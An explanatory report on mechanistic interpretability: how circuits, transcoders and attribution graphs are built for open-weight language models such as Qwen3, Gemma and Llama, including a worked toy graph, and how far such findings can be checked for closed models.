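# Attribution graphs and circuit tracing in open-weight language models, and whether the findings transfer to closed models

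## What is a circuit in a language model, and what can outsiders see of one?

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for working out how a language model arrived at a particular output. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the billions of weights, or parameters, that determine what the network computes, and these come with no explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computation from the weights. They call a set of internal units, and the connections between them, a circuit if the model produces some behaviour through them. Since 2025, many of these researchers have drawn circuits as attribution graphs, each of which shows how the units active on one prompt led to one output.

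Nearly all of this work requires access to a model's internals. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and read or change any of its weights and activations. Outsiders can only query a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and receive text and sometimes token probabilities. The most widely used assistants run on closed models, while most published circuits come from small open-weight ones. Whether findings carry over from one to the other is a question about mechanisms, so this report explains those first.

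### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which processes text as tokens. These are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes very small transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In such vocabularies, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Because an answer can span several tokens, experiments that compare two possible answers usually compare their first tokens.

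The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, so that after the last layer

final vector = token's starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added.

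Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to it. (A rescaling step before each layer complicates the arithmetic, but for any one prompt it amounts to a fixed multiplier.)

To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts logits into probabilities: the probability of token a is e^logit(a) divided by the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. That denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two candidates:

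log P(a) − log P(b) = logit(a) − logit(b).

This difference is the log-odds between the two answers, and many of the experiments in the field use it as their measure.

A transformer without any layers could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and little else. Attention heads supply the rest of the context by moving information from earlier positions to later ones. If x(s) is the residual stream at position s, the output of a head at position t is

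output(t) = Σ over s of A(t,s) · W_O W_V x(s).

The attention weights A(t,s) determine how much the head takes from each position. They are computed from the query and key matrices, and Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the QK circuit. The other half, the OV circuit, consists of the value and output matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what the head copies from a position and what it adds at the destination. In one of their examples, the current token is "K", the head attends back to "Israel", and the copied information raises the probability of "nes", to form "Knesset". The separation also explains some odd errors. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it takes the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at".

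The separation is also useful in practice. If we record the attention weights from a run of an attention-only model and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, which is far easier to analyse. Attribution graphs rely on the same technique.

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the part of each layer that processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of values, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the size of the residual stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. When the residual stream matches a neuron's input pattern, the neuron activates and adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and appear to do much of the work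 of recalling facts. They are also harder to interpret than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their small models and reported having much less success with them.

### Why single neurons were hard to read

Reading an MLP one neuron at a time, by looking for what the texts that most activate each neuron have in common, can be misleading. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven open-weight Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect particular phrases. One neuron in the smallest model looked like a near-perfect phrase detector until they ran it over more text and found it was also active on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated word sequences. In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on German words beginning with "Schönhe",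 so someone who looked only at that list would have taken it for a neuron about German.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard treatment. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can assign a concept to each of these with some interference, provided that few of the concepts are present at once. Two-word phrases suit this arrangement well because only one can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that were each active on "social security" and on many other things, but the sum of their activations identified the phrase almost perfectly.

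Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough of them to give each concept its own. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned units that had replaced them.

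Those learned units are called features here. Each is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one concept. In most methods, a feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and the activations at a given moment are approximately a weighted sum of a few such directions. Researchers obtain features by training a second network on the language model's activations, so a feature is partly a product of that training.

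A circuit is a graph whose nodes are units such as attention heads, neurons or features, and whose edges are the routes by which one unit affects another. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. It uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also carries information about B. At the second B, the later head attends to that position and raises the probability of C. These two heads are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, but larger models have a more complicated version.

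### Changing a unit and watching the answer

An attribution graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention, which means changing an activation inside the model or changing the input, then observing the effect on the output.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tests Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on a question that takes two steps, from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. The model normally answers "Scar". When Yavuz set the 12 MLP neurons that seemed to matter most to zero at the last token of the prompt, it answered "Simba", as if it had stopped after the first step. The interpretability company Goodfire had earlier reported the same switch in the much larger Qwen3-32B after removing 18 neurons, which lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers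 left it at 0.91, so general damage does not explain the drop.

Zeroing shows that the model depended on those neurons, but it is weaker evidence about what they represent, because zero may be a value they never take in normal use. Yavuz ran the same procedure on ten other two-step questions, choosing 12 neurons separately for each. The model kept its answer on three of them. On another, about the *Mona Lisa*, it switched from "Italy" to "France", which was neither the right answer nor the intermediate one (Leonardo).

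In an experiment on capital-city questions, zeroing 12 neurons in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B cut the log-odds of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But the answer barely moved when Yavuz overwrote the same 12 neurons with the values they took on other capital questions, because their activations were nearly constant from one question to the next. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried anything about a specific capital such as Paris.

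For this reason researchers often prefer patching, in which they overwrite a unit with its value from a different, carefully chosen prompt. When Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model again answered "Simba". The same procedure gave the halfway answer in 9 of 11 questions, while patching random neurons never changed an answer. Part of the effect was still disruption, since patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead.

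Small coding errors can also spoil a test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to code "zero out this head" that zeroes numbers after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so the experiment does not isolate the intended head.

### From hand-made circuits to graphs of features

Researchers found the early circuits by hand, first in two-layer models in 2021 and then in larger models, with studies of induction heads in 2022. In 2023 another group published a circuit in GPT-2 small, an open-weight model of 124 million parameters, for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Automated methods soon followed. ACDC worked backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding any that made little difference. Edge attribution patching approximately estimated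 the importance of every connection at once, using two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Both methods returned circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, but knowing that MLP 14 matters explains rather little. Sparse autoencoders addressed that problem by learning features from a model's activations, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters. They did not show how one feature gives rise to another. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replaced the MLPs with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what an MLP computes, and drew the first attribution graphs.

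### What an outsider can reach

Everything described so far, apart from changing the prompt, requires the weights. A researcher who has the weights can record and overwrite any activation, then rerun the model. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists feature sets for Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Olmo and gpt-oss, all open-weight models. A closed model's developer can do the same experiments on its own model, and Anthropic has published circuits from Claude, but nobody outside the company can rerun those experiments.

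Some interfaces to closed models return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each step. If "Scar" and "Simba" both appear in the list, an outsider can subtract one log-probability from the other to get the same log-odds measure that Yavuz used. The outsider can then reword the question or swap in a different film and see how much the log-odds change. They still can't see the neurons, and they can't calculate the log-odds if either name is missing from the list.

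Other interfaces return only text. An outsider can still estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times, but the estimate is coarse. With 100 samples, its standard error can be as large as five percentage points, and an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually not appear.

A model's text output can offer hints about its mechanism. The three small models in Yavuz's study answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step ones, and their typical mistake was to give the halfway answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This pattern fits a model that works out the country first and then sometimes fails to take the second step, but it fits equally well a model that never takes two steps and names the place it most associates with Hamlet. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can give the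 same outputs by different internal algorithms, and that telling them apart requires access to activations, which outsiders often lack.

An outsider who wants to know how a closed model works usually studies an open-weight model as a stand-in, or surrogate. This can fail in three ways. The attribution graph may describe the surrogate inaccurately. The surrogate may do the task differently from the closed model. And even if both models use the same mechanism, the outsider may have no experiment that would show that they do.

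## How are a model's computations turned into readable features?

Most attribution graphs take their features from transcoders because a transcoder stands in for a step of the model's computation. Sparse autoencoders came earlier and their features are about as easy to read, but they only describe the model's state between two steps.

### Why circuit work uses transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, and rebuilds the same vector from a few features:

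f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and the function σ sets most of the feature activations f to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature. The output x̂ is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

Tracing these features through an MLP is difficult because each is usually a mixture of very many neurons, which all apply their own nonlinear functions (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Suppose a patching experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate a feature after it. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames would have this effect on another prompt.

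A transcoder uses the same two formulas with a different target. Its input is the MLP's input, and training pushes its output towards the MLP's output. The nonlinear step now takes place inside the features, and one transcoder's output reaches the next by simple addition to the residual stream (or through attention, which needs separate treatment). The direct contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is therefore

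activation of i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j).

Only the first factor, the activation of feature i, changes with the prompt, because the product of the two vectors is fixed by the weights. If that product is 0.5, feature i adds 1 to the input of feature j when feature i's activation is 2, and nothing when feature i is inactive.

Researchers can also find which tokens activate a feature directly by multiplying its encoder vector by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They could tell that it responded to European surnames, mostly Polish, without looking at any text.

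These fixed connections are harder to use in large numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs, found that many of the strongest connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. With millions of features in one residual stream, some pairs are strongly connected by chance. This is one reason most circuit tracing is done on a single prompt at a time, where inactive features can be ignored.

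### Whether the features are the right ones

Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, and tried to interpret each without knowing which method it came from. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, a very small difference.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger one with an automated test. A language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it, and then uses the explanation to guess which of 100 other passages activate it as well. On the small Pythia-160M the guesses were right 78.7% of the time for transcoder features and 70.2% for autoencoder features, where guessing at random would give 50%. But the plain transcoder was not a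 better substitute for the MLP. Putting it into the model raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, against 1.10% for the autoencoder. The loss only improved, to 0.73%, when they added a skip connection, a matrix that passes a linear function of the input straight to the output:

ŷ = W_dec f + W_skip x + b_dec.

On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the skip version scored 79.6% and the autoencoder scored 75.8%. The skip version also raised the loss a third as much as the autoencoder did.

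A feature that is easy to describe may still not be one the model uses. To test this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. This forced the neurons to specialize, giving the researchers known units to compare with learned features. They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared the learned vectors with the vectors the neurons add to the residual stream. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower.

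The test favors the transcoder, because the MLP it imitated had the same form, width and number of active units. Given that, 0.709 is not very high. The transcoder reproduced the MLP with an error of only 1%, yet its features only partly matched the real units. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder computes its output the way the model does.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

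The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Dunefsky and colleagues used it with the loss

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations),

where y is the MLP's output and the constant λ sets the price of activity. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. This penalty also makes strong activations more expensive than weak ones, so training tends to shrink all of them. TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and outputs zero below it. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.6 stays 0.6.

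A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, so tracing a whole model requires one for every layer. This is difficult because models often repeat the same information across layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the rescaling step before each layer makes older information fainter, so later layers have to amplify whatever the model still needs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a long chain of features that all represented Copenhagen.

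They therefore used cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder for the MLP output at that layer and at each later one. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream that layer ℓ reads, the formulas are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k).

The reconstruction of layer 5's MLP, for example, adds up what the features of layers 1 to 5 write there. Training covers all layers at once and minimizes

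Σ over ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ over all features i of tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i).

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however active it is, and the total approximates a count of the active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the feature's decoder vectors taken together. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long.

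In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer version reduced the chain to a few features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the model works that way, the cross-layer version leaves that out.

### The quality Anthropic reached

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders of several sizes on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest gave these results:

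| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token (average) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

In both cases, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at a given token. The error for Haiku is nearly twice as large, although its transcoder has three times as many features and more of them are active at a time.

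A harder test is to replace all the MLPs at once and let the model run. Each transcoder then receives the imperfect output of the earlier ones, which is unlike its training data, and the errors accumulate. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from an open dataset of ordinary training text, but kept only those for which the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes tokens that are trivial to predict, on which the two models would probably agree more often. The 50% figure therefore applies only to moderately difficult tokens that the original gets right. Because the replacement model often disagrees with the original, attribution graphs use a corrected version that matches the original exactly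 on one prompt.

Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on reconstruction, sparsity and readability. Both did much better than the model's own neurons with the weak activations set to zero.

Naming the features is a separate source of error. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a kind of check few other subjects allow, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for any sum ending in 5.

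Features can also be narrower than their labels. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model better but split its concepts into more specialized features.

### Cost, and what open groups found

A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of memory and compute because of its decoders. In a model with L layers, the features of the first layer need L decoder matrices, those of the second need L − 1, and so on, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. Per-layer transcoders need only L. For a 16-layer model, that is 136 decoder matrices instead of 16.

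Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train transcoders for two open-weight models on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. A transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours. On a machine with eight H100s, training would take a little over a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger. They also found that cross-layer transcoders performed at least as well as per-layer ones for the same amount of compute, since they need fewer features to reach a given quality.

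Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode then split the work of testing the alternatives on open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported the results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). They mainly measured the replacement score, which is roughly the share of a graph's influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to reconstruction errors. On GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones that had about the same number of parameters and four times as many features per layer. The difference was moderate, so a group with little hardware doesn't lose much by training per-layer transcoders.

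The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU worked best for cross-layer transcoders but needed careful tuning, and bad settings left many features dead, meaning they never activated. TopK lets the user set the number of active features directly, but it also tends to produce dead features. The researchers also advise training with five to ten times more active features than are wanted in the finished graph, then removing the unimportant ones.

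Skip connections gave mixed results. They lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 small but did not improve the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip matrix passes on the errors of earlier layers along with the useful signal. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped somewhat. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's report on its transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, also found that skip connections lowered the error, and that the graph needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence. But the report showed the second result on only one prompt, with a 1-billion-parameter model, while the GPT-2 comparison used 260 prompts. Skip connections may be more useful in larger models, but two small comparisons with different measures can't establish that.

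Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

The two reports disagree about how much it matters to shuffle the training tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled tokens gave significantly worse transcoders, while Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but hardly changed the result. This matters for small groups because full shuffling requires storing the activations first, and the activations for 1 billion tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes.

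The five groups also found that transcoders of any architecture can break the shape of a model's representation into pieces. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but transcoder features for addition look like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. This can happen because the loss measures whether the output is correct, not whether the shape is preserved. A graph can therefore correctly describe how the model computes a particular sum without showing the general method.

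### Training libraries and the models they cover

In August 2025, EleutherAI released a library for training cross-layer transcoders on limited hardware. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced it together with finished transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The library computes activations during training, so they don't have to be stored.

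Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, instead store the activations in compressed form. For a run on 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, this cut storage from about 20 terabytes to 4 but added some rounding error to the activations. Their library also splits the features across several chips and computes only the active part of the decoder once the activations are sparse enough. They used it to train 65,536 features for each of the model's 16 layers in 17 hours on eight H100s. The resulting transcoder has about 18 billion decoder weights, for a model with little more than 1 billion weights, and accounts for roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

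Most users download transcoders that are already trained. The widest set, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model. Most of the others are listed on the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open library for drawing attribution graphs. Per-layer transcoders also exist for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses them to argue that many transcoder features are really single neurons.

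| Open-weight models | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | none listed | 20B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | none listed |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B and 8B | 1B |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |

(M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.)

The transcoder sets differ in design as well as size. The Qwen3 transcoders use plain ReLU and have 163,840 features per layer, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The Gemma 3 transcoders use JumpReLU, come with and without skip connections, and have about 16,000 or 262,000 features per layer. Differences between a Qwen3 graph and a Gemma 3 graph may therefore come from the transcoders or from the models themselves.

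All of these transcoders replace only MLPs, although Neuronpedia also offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which sparse units replace the attention layers too. Researchers working with unusual data may still have to train their own transcoders. For instance, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes new per-layer transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained on a purpose-built dataset to trace how the model handles images together with text.

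## How is an attribution graph built for one prompt?

To build an attribution graph, the researcher first runs the model once on a prompt, for example "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model might complete with "Austin". The researcher records the residual stream, MLP outputs, attention weights and rescaling factors at every layer and token position. The transcoders then compute from the recorded residual stream which features are active and how strongly. The rest of the graph is calculated from these values. Ameisen and colleagues developed this method from an earlier one by Dunefsky and colleagues, which traced one path at a time backwards from a chosen feature. The newer method adds cross-layer features, nodes for whatever the transcoders miss, and a rule for pruning the whole graph at once.

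### An exact copy for one prompt

To make the replacement model match the original, the method measures what the transcoders got wrong at each layer and position:

error(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ).

If the MLP wrote (3.0, 1.0) to the residual stream and the transcoders' reconstruction is (2.5, 1.2), the error is (0.5, −0.2). The local replacement model adds this vector back as a constant, so every layer writes exactly what the original layer wrote.

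The method also fixes the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values, which makes attention and rescaling linear, as in the attention-only models described earlier. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which each feature turns on.

On this prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original, but only because the error terms make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what a head carried from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

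### Nodes and edges

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes, and each layer has one error node per position. A ten-token prompt in a 26-layer model therefore has 260 error nodes, and with about a hundred active features per token it has roughly 1,000 feature nodes. According to its PyPI page, the *circuit-tracer* library creates output nodes for the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

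The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t is the source's activation times a weight:

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ over layers ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1 of (decoder vector of s for layer ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ → ℓ_t) · (encoder vector of t).

The sum is needed because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers before t reads the residual stream. J is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at one place on the residual stream at a later place, here with all the frozen parts treated as constants. It adds up every route between the two places. On each step of a route, information either stays at its position in the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. When no head carries anything from s to t, the edge weight is the product of decoder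 and encoder vectors from the previous section.

Suppose a "Texas" feature is active at the token "Dallas" with activation 5, and a "say Austin" feature is active at the last token, "is". One head attends from "is" back to "Dallas" with weight 0.5. Suppose also that passing the "Texas" decoder vector through the head's OV matrix and taking the dot product with the "say Austin" encoder vector gives 1.2. The weight w between the two features is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the edge is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Edges from tokens and error nodes use the same formula without the activation, because their vectors already have their full size.

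Since every step is linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, the number that the encoder produces before the threshold is applied:

h_t = Σ over all sources s of edge(s → t).

This sum is complete because the error nodes account for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

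One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one target. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features, which increases with prompt length. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, which is also the library's default.

### A toy graph worked by hand

A graph with one token, two features, two error nodes and one output is small enough to calculate by hand. The numbers are invented.

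| Target | Incoming edges | Shares after normalizing |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 from "Dallas", 1 from error 1 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| "say Austin" | 3 from "Texas", 1 from "Dallas" | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Output "Austin" | 6 from "say Austin", 1 from "Texas", 3 from error 2 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |

The pre-activation of "Texas" is 4 + 1 = 5, that of "say Austin" is 4, and the output receives 10 in total. An edge of 3 supplies 75% of the input to "say Austin" but only 30% of the input to the output, so raw edges are hard to compare across targets. The method therefore divides the absolute value of each edge by the total for its target, which gives the shares in the last column.

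The influence of a node on the output is the sum over all paths from it to the output, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares. Working backwards from "Austin":

- "say Austin" has 0.60.
- "Texas" has 0.10 directly, plus 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.55.
- "Dallas" has 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 through "say Austin", plus 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 through "Texas", for a total of 0.59.
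- Error 1 has 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11.
- Error 2 has 0.30.

"Dallas" has no direct edge to the output, yet it has more influence than "Texas". The token and the two errors are the only nodes without inputs, and their influences add up to 0.59 + 0.11 + 0.30 = 1. The influences of nodes without inputs always add up to 1, because the shares into each target sum to 1 and so all of the influence passes back from node to node until it reaches a token or an error. The two features are not part of the sum because their influence passes back to their inputs.

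For a graph with thousands of nodes, the same calculation uses a matrix A that holds the share of each source (column) in the input of each target (row). A contains the paths with one step, A² those with two, and so on:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. "Dallas" reaches "Austin" by two paths of two steps, worth 0.15 and 0.08, and one path of three steps, worth 0.36, which again makes 0.59. The series ends because edges only run forwards through the layers. If the graph has several outputs, the method averages their rows of B, weighted by each output's probability.

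The same matrix gives two scores for how much of the graph consists of readable units. The replacement score, introduced in the previous section, is the share of influence that traces back to a token, which is 0.59 here. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error, weighted by the node's influence. That share is 0.7 for the output, 1 for "say Austin" and 0.8 for "Texas", so the score is (0.7 × 1 + 1 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.55) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.55) = 0.81.

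Taking absolute values has the drawback of discarding each edge's sign. If a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, its pre-activation is only 1, yet the two sources get shares of 0.53 and 0.47. A node can therefore rank high because it suppresses the answer. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, but that leaves suppression out of the ranking.

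### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then recompute the shares among the remaining nodes, score each edge by its share times its target's influence, and keep the top-scoring edges that make up about 98% of the total score. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

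They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graphs readable. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. In the toy graph, the five influences add up to 2.15. "Say Austin" and "Dallas" together account for 55% of this, and "Texas" brings the total to 80.9%. The published pseudocode keeps a node only if the running total stays within the threshold, so it would remove "Texas" at 80% and keep it at 81%. A single node matters less in a graph with hundreds, but a step missing from a pruned graph may have fallen just below the cutoff.

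Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds, counting every removed node as an error:

| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could read all 27 nodes of the smallest graph in an afternoon, but that graph leaves out a large part of the computation that produced the answer.

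### Supernodes and a real graph

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented name. They gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalizations and contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes.

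In the simplified graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a supernode that feeds another, which promotes the word's first letter in the right position. For example, the "Analytics" supernode feeds "say _A". The letter supernodes lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output. Other features represent being inside an acronym, and being inside one that starts with N. "National" has almost no influence, even though the model has to skip its letter. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

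The researchers checked the graph by reversing the sign of every activation in a supernode and measuring the effect on the other supernodes, with attention still frozen. Reversing the supernode for a word weakened the supernode for its initial, and "say DA_" weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Reversing "say _A" hardly changed the answer until they made the intervention five times stronger. One reason is that this supernode contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six. A weak effect is therefore not good evidence that a step is unimportant, because the researchers may have found only part of it.

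The weight of an edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the share of input that each member of the target receives from the source. Each member is weighted by the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own supernode. For example, suppose one "Texas" feature gets all its input from "Dallas", while another gets half from "Dallas" and half from the first "Texas" feature. The edge from "Dallas" to the "Texas" supernode then has weight (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.83.

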